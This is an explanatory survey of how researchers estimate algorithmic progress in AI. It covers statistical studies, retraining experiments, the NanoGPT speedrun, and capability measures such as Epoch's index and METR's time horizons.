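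Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require training a model with old methods on one of today's largest budgets, which would be very expensive. Frontier progress could even be faster than catch-up progress if old methods gained little from extra compute, because no affordable amount of scaling would then make up for the lack of new methods.

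### Working out the share

If frontier training compute grows fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year, the share of progress from algorithms depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is correct.

| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Orders of magnitude | Algorithmic share | Share at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 0.48 | 41% | 20% to 72% |
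| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.78 | 53% | 0% to 71% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold (2 to 200) | 1.78 | 72% | 30% to 77% |

The ranges are of different kinds. The first is a 95% confidence interval, the second is the spread of results across model families, and the third is the author's 80% interval for the coming year. Each study also measures something different, so the rising shares in the table aren't a trend.

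The 72% also combines catch-up by cheaper models with compute growth in the largest ones, so it is not a true share of frontier progress. If algorithms at the frontier improved 60-fold a year while compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow 300-fold a year. With the average k of 0.168, capability would then rise by 0.96 units a year. The Rosetta Stone paper finds a frontier trend of only 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Even the lowest k, 0.12, would imply a rise of 0.68, just above that interval.

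### Why the split is hard to measure

Compute budgets and calendar time have increased together, so it is difficult to tell which of them made models better. Suppose frontier training compute grows exactly fivefold a year and capability rises by exactly 0.55 units a year. These rates don't determine how much of the gain to attribute to compute and how much to time. Every row below fits them equally well.

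| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Implied algorithmic progress | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20-fold | 65% |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5.3-fold | 51% |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3.1-fold | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.25-fold | 12% |

The first three values of k are the Llama 3.1 estimate, the average and the Llama 2 estimate, while the last is hypothetical. To choose between the rows, researchers need models that depart from the trend, such as small models trained with recent methods. But developers may base their choice of compute and data on how good their methods are.

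Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could distort the 2024 estimate, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimate includes some of the algorithms' benefit in the effect of data and understates algorithmic progress. If those laboratories use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the estimate overstates algorithmic progress.

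Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden quality and dataset size produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%. These figures depend on how much the simulation lets laboratories differ, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure its size in the real data.

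Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β on training data is about 0.37, but the 2024 study puts it at around 0.04. Because the rate of progress has β in its denominator, Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the study overstates the growth rate by a factor of about nine. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce progress from 2.7-fold a year to 12% a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, the algorithmic share would fall from 38% to about 6%.

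That is an extreme reading. Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But Epoch AI's survey, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The Rosetta Stone method is less prone to this error because it estimates k from models with the same recipe, but this means relying on very few models.

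### If algorithmic progress depends on compute

Splitting progress into shares suggests that algorithms would have improved just as fast if compute had grown more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. They use the Jones equation, but with the compute that laboratories spend on experiments as the only research input. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows r times as fast as experimental compute, where r is the returns parameter. If compute for experiments and for training both grow at the rate g, the result is

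growth of effective compute = (1 + r) × g

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If g halves, growth in the time horizon halves too, because slower growth in compute also slows research.

In this model the algorithmic share is r / (1 + r), whatever the growth rate of compute. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, r is 0.78 and the share is 44%. If the growth rate of compute then halves, to 2.2-fold a year, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 1.9-fold and the share is still 44%. The share could therefore stay steady even if research slowed a lot.

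To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly estimating their time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose almost linearly with compute, with a similar slope in both families. After they adjusted for the balance of parameters and data, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within each group. The estimated slope, γ, was 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They used this slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

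They don't regard this evidence as decisive, since it comes from only two families and the line levels off slightly at the top. It also supports only half of the model, because comparing models with the same algorithms shows the effect of training compute but not whether experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve.

The assumption makes a large difference to forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under a simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

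Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays even longer. In a version of the model that includes them, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing while the growth rate of compute halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

All these projections leave out the possibility that AI systems could do enough research to compensate for scarcer compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until software progress becomes self-sustaining in this way. They also assume that time horizons have grown at a constant rate since 2019, whereas the Rosetta Stone paper cites evidence that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. If compute growth did not speed up at the same time, the past ratio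 of time-horizon growth to compute growth is a poor guide to the future.

### Has the pace itself fallen?

None of these studies shows algorithmic progress slowing, but most of them could not have detected a moderate slowdown. If progress fell from threefold to twofold a year, the halving time would lengthen from 7.6 months to 12, and both are within the 2024 study's confidence interval. The higher estimates since then don't show an acceleration either, because they include some gains from later stages of training and, in MIRI's case, measure catch-up.

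*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closest to claiming a slowdown. It guesses that progress in reducing pre-training loss had dropped somewhat below threefold a year over the previous two or three years, partly because developers had shifted attention to reinforcement learning and better data. Those efforts can make a model more useful without improving its loss, so the guess for overall algorithmic progress is higher, at about 4.5-fold a year. A study that measured only pre-training loss could find a slowdown even if research as a whole had sped up.

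Ho and colleagues found that the algorithmic share of progress declined up to 2023, but it may have risen since. A writer at Redwood Research judged that most progress in the two years to May 2025 came from algorithms. On this view, a new system trained with the latest methods but only as much compute as GPT-4 would not be much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

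## Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

Statistical studies infer the effect of better methods from published models that also differ in size, data and age. Researchers can separate these influences by training models themselves. They keep the data and the target score the same, change one method and measure how much compute each version needs to reach the target. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on algorithmic progress, although they use small models.

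### Most inventions save little compute

Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT used this approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They started with a small modern transformer and swapped its components, one at a time, for older versions. These included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training), the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, and the method for tracking word order.

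Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. The optimiser and normalisation helped most, while changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

The savings also overlapped. The team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. In orders of magnitude, the predicted gain is about 50% larger than the measured one.

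Some inventions were hard to test this way, so the team took estimates for them from other papers. These inventions were better training data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Even with them included, the total gain for small models is about 76-fold.

### A few inventions are worth more in large models

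To test whether the savings depended on size, the team trained models of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77. In contrast, a transformer with older components lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

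A little algebra shows why this matters for measuring progress. Suppose that, as compute C increases, loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one, leaving aside the loss that no model can avoid. The compute saved by switching is then

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the new method saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. If q is larger, that percentage grows as developers use more compute.

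Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing at its historical rate of about 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year. These two rates imply an exponent of about 0.35 in the formula, so ten times the compute makes the advantage over the LSTM about 2.2 times as large. If compute grew only twofold a year, the apparent rate of progress would drop to 27%, even though the methods would be the same. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so its rate of progress by that measure is zero.

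How fast algorithms improve each year therefore depends on how much compute a developer uses and which old method serves as the baseline. At a very small budget of 10^16 operations, the team estimates the total gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with large budgets have gained far more from the same inventions.

The team estimates that, at 2023 compute budgets, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to a rule that had led developers to put too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more data, added a factor of 3.7. The other changes added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes,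 the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, together account for 88%.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but in orders of magnitude it is 3.5 compared with 4.3, or about 81% of the original estimate. Gundlach's team suggests that better data and many small inventions could account for the difference, or that its own extrapolation could be inaccurate.

That extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument because it goes from very small models to budgets of about 10^22 operations. If the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain, but the totals are sensitive to that gap. Few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale well enough to narrow it. The experiments could also underestimate the gain, since a component that saves the same percentage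 in every small model might save more in a very large one. The work covers inventions only through 2023, so it leaves out the later training methods behind reasoning models.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition provides the clearest record of progress on a fixed task. Since May 2024, volunteers have tried to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, and contestants can't change the text they train on. The project's page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists each record with its date and code. The starting point was a 45-minute run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators.

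The table's May 2026 record comes from djdumpling (2026), *modded nanoGPT WR*, and its June 2026 record comes from Wang (2026), who announced it on social media. The other records come from the project's page. The last column shows how many times training speed doubled.

| Date | Main change | Training time | Seconds saved | Percentage saved | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 to 31.4 min | 816 | 30% | 0.52 |
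| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 390 | 21% | 0.33 |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention library | 7.2 to 5.03 min | 130 | 30% | 0.52 |
| January 2025 | Several changes to attention and optimiser | 3.14 to 2.99 min | 9 | 4.8% | 0.07 |
| May 2025 | Chips compute and communicate at once | 2.990 to 2.979 min | 0.7 | 0.4% | 0.005 |
| May 2026 | Adjustable correction to attention | 81.8 to 81.2 s | 0.6 | 0.7% | 0.011 |
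| June 2026 | AI-assisted entry | 79.7 to 77.3 s | 2.4 | 3.0% | 0.043 |

The records set in June and November 2024 each cut training time by 30%, but the November record saved less than a sixth as many seconds. The records set in May 2025 and May 2026 saved about the same amount of time, but the percentage cut was twice as large in 2026 because the run was already much shorter.

Individual records are uneven, so a comparison of whole years is more informative.

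| Measure | May 2024 to May 2025 | May 2025 to May 2026 | First year divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved | 2,521 | 98 | 26 |
| Doublings of speed | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Percentage of training time saved | 93% | 55% | 1.7 |

Progress slowed on every measure, but by very different amounts. The seconds column overstates the slowdown, since nobody could save 2,521 seconds from a 179-second run. The percentage column understates it, because no saving can exceed 100%. Doublings are the fairest guide for a forecaster. By that measure, progress in the second year was slightly less than a third as fast as in the first.

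The slowdown took place early. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. By then, training was 31 times as fast as at the start. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing techniques for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented during the competition for a factor of 1.6. Most of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, brought a simple program up to the standard of current research. A third of later records came from new inventions.

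The first year therefore measures how fast contestants caught up with what other researchers already knew, so the drop from 3.9 doublings to 1.1 is not evidence that new ideas had become three times harder to find.

Even the later progress came in bursts. After the organisers re-timed the 21st record under new rules, the best time improved by only about 1% between then and late May 2025, so the first five months of that year would have suggested that progress had almost stopped. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports sixteen changes later that year that saved between half a second and four seconds each. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) describes a January 2026 record that used a new technique for giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring words. That record saved 5.6 seconds, or 5% to 6%, a larger gain than many of the records a year earlier.

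### How much effort each gain took

A slower pace could mean that people were trying less hard, so a follow-up study by METR (2026) estimated the human labour behind the records. Two prolific contributors recalled in interviews that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then scaled up the estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own figures.

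Each 1% improvement since January 2025 has taken about 16 hours of work, with no clear upward trend. Over this period, training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones equation, a constant amount of work per 1% improvement means that β is close to 0, so research was no harder at the end than at the beginning. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

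METR's estimates for the whole competition look less favourable. Each 1% cost about $200 of labour before the 19th record and about $2,500 afterwards. Most of that increase probably comes from the switch from imported ideas to original ones, which METR estimates take about eight times as much effort per 1%.

The returns parameter, r, depends heavily on how much earlier work one counts. According to METR's figures, the total value of labour was about $50,000 by the 19th record and $250,000 by April 2026. Cumulative effort therefore doubled 2.3 times while speed doubled 1.2 times, which gives an r of about 0.5. But the $50,000 excludes the work of outside researchers whose ideas contestants imported. If the true starting total was $200,000, the $200,000 added since then only doubled it, and r would be 1.2. So the same competition could support an r above or below the threshold of 1, even if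 everyone agreed on the hours that contestants worked.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original study of time horizons, had earlier tried simpler measures of effort. When the record stood at 23.5 times the original speed, he compared performance with lines of code and with the number of people who had bookmarked the project. Improvements were getting smaller and taking more code. He argued that a large burst of software progress would be likely only if AI researchers were exponentially faster than human ones.

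One objection in the discussion that followed was that a flattening curve on Kwa's graphs can't settle whether growth would accelerate. In the standard growth model, performance plotted against effort is a straight line with slope r when both axes are logarithmic. Kwa's graphs used a logarithmic scale only for performance, if at all, and on those axes the curve flattens even when r is 2, which is well above the threshold for accelerating growth. Another participant expected any one part of AI training to run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa replied that the 53 changes made so far had touched nearly every part of the model, and that the main differences from frontier research were scale and data.

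Kwa also conceded that progress can be very fast without accelerating without limit, and suggested that the relevant threshold for r might be nearer 0.75 than 1. His observation about smaller gains was sound, but lines of code are a poor measure of research effort. The May 2026 record changed only about 15 lines, but djdumpling's team tried a couple of dozen other approaches before finding it. One contributor METR interviewed spent 40 hours on a small change, while the AI model's estimate was about seven.

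### How far the speedrun applies to larger models

The competition's model has 124 million parameters, far fewer than a modern commercial system, but some of the competition's inventions have proved useful at much larger scales. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted the Muon optimiser. According to the project's page, contestants also scaled up their October 2024 method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched GPT-2's performance on a standard benchmark at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version. On the small model, that month's methods were about 3.5 times as fast as the original, so much of the gain carried over to the larger model, but probably not all of it.

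Methods that would help in a long training run can fail in a short race. Djdumpling's team tried several optimisers that need more than 1,500 steps to become effective, which is longer than the entire run. If the most valuable inventions are those whose benefits grow with compute, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, a two-minute race is poorly suited to finding them.

Contestants have tuned their code to this one target for two years. djdumpling describes the code as having become a "tight local optimum", where replacing almost any component made the result worse because people had adjusted everything else to suit it. The successful change added something new rather than replacing a component. Such diminishing returns come partly from having a fixed goal. Unlike contestants, frontier researchers can move on to new types of data or training when an old line of work stops yielding gains.

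Effort has also changed, which counting only calendar time would hide. METR's estimates imply about 45 hours of work a month before the 19th record and almost 90 afterwards, so the pace in doublings fell while effort rose. Automated systems now add to that effort. The company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on a version of the competition and released logs from about 10,000 training runs. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed records set by humans to keep improving.

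### Is efficiency progress really exponential?

Steven Byrnes uses Gundlach's results to question the usual view of steady exponential progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or at most about 30% a year. He thinks published rates are higher because they combine several different things.

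Byrnes criticizes Ho and colleagues' estimate because of how it treats gains that depend on scale. Suppose a transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets, and that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones. The statistical method would still show a tenfold algorithmic improvement over the next seven years, or 39% a year. Byrnes considers this misleading because, in the example, nobody improved the algorithm during those years.

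A reader replied that the method should in principle be able to avoid this error because the data include many models of different dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the analysis should find no progress. The reader accepted that the overlap between compute and date makes the results very noisy. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since endorsed Gundlach's main point about how scale-dependent inventions affect his method.

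Byrnes argues that engineering improvements, such as code that keeps chips busier, can produce large savings when the first version of a program is inefficient but can't compound forever, because a chip can't exceed its theoretical maximum. These improvements are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys many more chips, and delays between them cut the figure to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who multiplied that gain by the growth in the number of chips would overestimate total progress, because the company has only regained its old efficiency.

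Byrnes suspects that double-counting of this kind explains part of Amodei's estimate of fourfold progress a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Some readers answered that Amodei was describing the current rate and may think it was slower in the past. Byrnes doubts that the rate has risen much, because researchers in 2020 had more easy improvements to find. One reader pointed out that many more researchers are now looking for improvements. Neither side offered a measurement that would settle whether the rate has risen.

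Byrnes checked his account with nanochat, Karpathy's program for training small language models. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy says that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and that he could beat its score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73 in January 2026. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, which at first looks like strong evidence of rapid algorithmic progress.

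Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Without hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The learning algorithm alone improves by only 26% a year. He offers this split as a plausible guess and did not test it, so the nanochat result is consistent with his account but does not show that it is correct. Testing it would require retraining the model with the old data and new methods, and then with the new data and old methods.

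The speedrun provides a partial test because its data stay fixed. Parker Whitfill has compared its results with the original GPT-2, as has Hans Gundlach in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. According to METR, both find that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. This is faster than Byrnes's figure for learning algorithms but slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly threefold a year. Whitfill's and Gundlach's overall totals differ much more. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold gain in training speed on the same hardware, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. Nanochat can't independently confirm these results because Karpathy took many of its improvements from the speedrun.

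Other replies led Byrnes to revise his essay. One reader listed how fully developers use their chips, with figures ranging from 30% in a 2019 system to 55% in a 2024 one and no steady rise. Byrnes took this to support his view that much engineering work only keeps efficiency from falling as chip clusters grow. The same reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of more than 40 inventions, and that Muon alone might give a twofold saving. Gundlach answered that the paper covers only the years up to 2023, which excludes Muon and most of the others. Byrnes raised his estimate of the gains beyond the transformer and Chinchilla from 3–5x to about 10x.

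## What capability trends show

Retraining experiments isolate the effect of individual methods, but only in small models. Capability trends cover the most advanced systems, but they combine the effects of everything developers did to improve those systems. The two most widely used measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. *AI 2027* used the time horizon as evidence. The ECI is measured in points and the time horizon in minutes, so a steady rise in one can correspond to an accelerating rise in the other.

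### Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes ECI as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. It uses the Rosetta Stone paper's method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

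Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. Because the formula depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predictions. Epoch AI therefore has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is, which it does by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

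The percentage change between two ECI scores therefore depends on the values chosen for the anchors. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is 11% higher than GPT-5's 150. If the anchors had been set at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 67, which is 34% higher than GPT-5's 50. With either pair of anchors, the gain is 17 points, or 85% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

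It is less clear whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. *General capability*, an essay that criticises such scales, likens ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on the formula. Suppose Epoch AI relabelled every score x as 2^(x/10) and rewrote the formula to match. The new scale would predict benchmark results equally well, but a steady gain of 10 points a year would become a doubling every year. One argument for the original spacing is that equal steps correspond to equal multiples of effective compute in the Rosetta Stone paper's model.

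### Minutes and doublings of the time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

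Here t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks at its horizon. In METR's first set of measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

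This formula is the same as ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Unlike ECI's scale, task length has a true zero, so both minutes and doublings are meaningful. Because log h takes the place of capability, gaining a constant number of ECI points a year resembles a constant number of doublings a year rather than a constant number of minutes.

METR originally reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend (METR, 2026). The yearly factors below are calculated from METR's 2026 doubling times.

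| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is the same for both sets partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and used its old estimates for them in both trends.

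With either set of tasks, growth is faster in the more recent periods. But changing the tasks alone lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two trends measure slightly different things. Percentage changes in a time horizon are therefore meaningful only for a particular set of tasks.

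### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A shorter doubling time since 2024 could be a real change or the result of choosing a convenient starting date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this by asking which of eight curves would have predicted later results best. It used four measures of capability:

- ECI
- METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
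- an index that it built from version 2 of WeirdML.

The curves ranged from steady progress to a forecast of infinite capability at a finite date.

| Curve | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays the same |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Differs between the two groups |
| Straight line with at most one bend | May change once, at a date chosen from the data |
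| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises in proportion to a power of elapsed time |
| Exponential | Rises at an ever faster rate |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted its curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon in minutes grew exponentially. An exponential curve means double-exponential growth, in which the number of doublings per year also grows exponentially. "Acceleration" therefore means that doublings came closer together, which is a stronger claim than exponential growth.

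To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early models, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. For the time horizon, the first round used models up to January 2024. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether dropping one model, or a block of data, would change which curve performed best.

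More frequent releases can look like faster progress if each new model counts as one data point. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between record-setting models. It reached the same main conclusions each time.

ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across the three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For example, if the time horizon of other models doubled every eight months, that of reasoning models would double every 2.7 to 4 months.

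The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in recent reinforcement learning. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

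Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the acceleration, because its analysis can't separate the effects of several changes that happened at about the same time. Reasoning models appeared, and developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation to run each model. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress on tasks whose answers can't be checked this way may not have sped up as much.

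The winning curve consists of two straight lines, so progress speeds up once and then continues at a faster, steady rate, whereas several of the other curves show further acceleration. Epoch AI found that some of these did nearly as well on individual measures, so it couldn't establish a precise growth rate. It also chose its candidate curves in 2026, when the success of reasoning models was obvious, and a forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

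### Steady in minutes, slower in doublings

METR's January 2026 table has a small example of how progress can be constant in absolute terms while slowing in relative terms. It lists horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). The last row below adds Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), for which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR estimate of 12 hours.

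| Interval | Months | Minutes gained | Minutes a month | Doublings a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 5.4 | 154 | 29 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 106 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 400 | 167 | 0.49 |

From the first two rows alone, one could correctly say either that progress had stayed constant at about 30 minutes a month or that it had halved, because the doubling time had risen from about 3 months to 6.

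The third row breaks both patterns. The gain in minutes is more than five times as large as before, and the doublings come faster than in either earlier interval. The comparison isn't exact, because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method in March 2026, after publishing the January table. A modest correction would make little difference. Lowering Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a fifth, for example, would make the later jump even larger.

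Three or four estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend. METR's 95% confidence intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 117 to 480 for GPT-5 and from 170 to 729 for Claude Opus 4.5. If GPT-5's true horizon were 164 minutes and the other two estimates were right, growth would have been exponential at a constant 0.27 doublings a month. If GPT-5's horizon were 150 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's were 500, the rate would have risen from 0.25 to 0.49 doublings a month.

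These examples treat the errors as independent. But METR tests every model on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would probably raise all the estimates. Comparisons between models may therefore be more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, the apparent slowdown in relative terms comes entirely from METR's change of tasks. With the old tasks, the three horizons were 56, 138 and 289 minutes, so the gain rose from 15 to 42 minutes a month and doublings rose from 0.24 to 0.30 a month.

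The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is even less certain. According to Lee, its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at METR's post-2024 rate. The lower end is slightly below the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so the data are compatible with almost no improvement between the two. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

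The intervals widen because METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks that the model fails. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human completion times for just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

### The sigmoid hypothesis

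The middle of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, also shows a constant gain in minutes. Growth along such a curve is nearly exponential at first, roughly linear around the inflection point, and then slower until it levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit this pattern at least as well as an exponential.

A sigmoid fitted to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, has an estimated inflection point of 6 June 2025. By this estimate, the period when horizons gained the most minutes was already over. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

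That comparison depends on the units of error. The sigmoid fit minimises squared errors in minutes, while METR's minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose one curve misses a 30-second horizon by a factor of ten and another misses a 173-minute horizon by only 10%. In squared minutes, the second error is about 15 times as large. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the newest models and gives little weight to the earlier years of exponential growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

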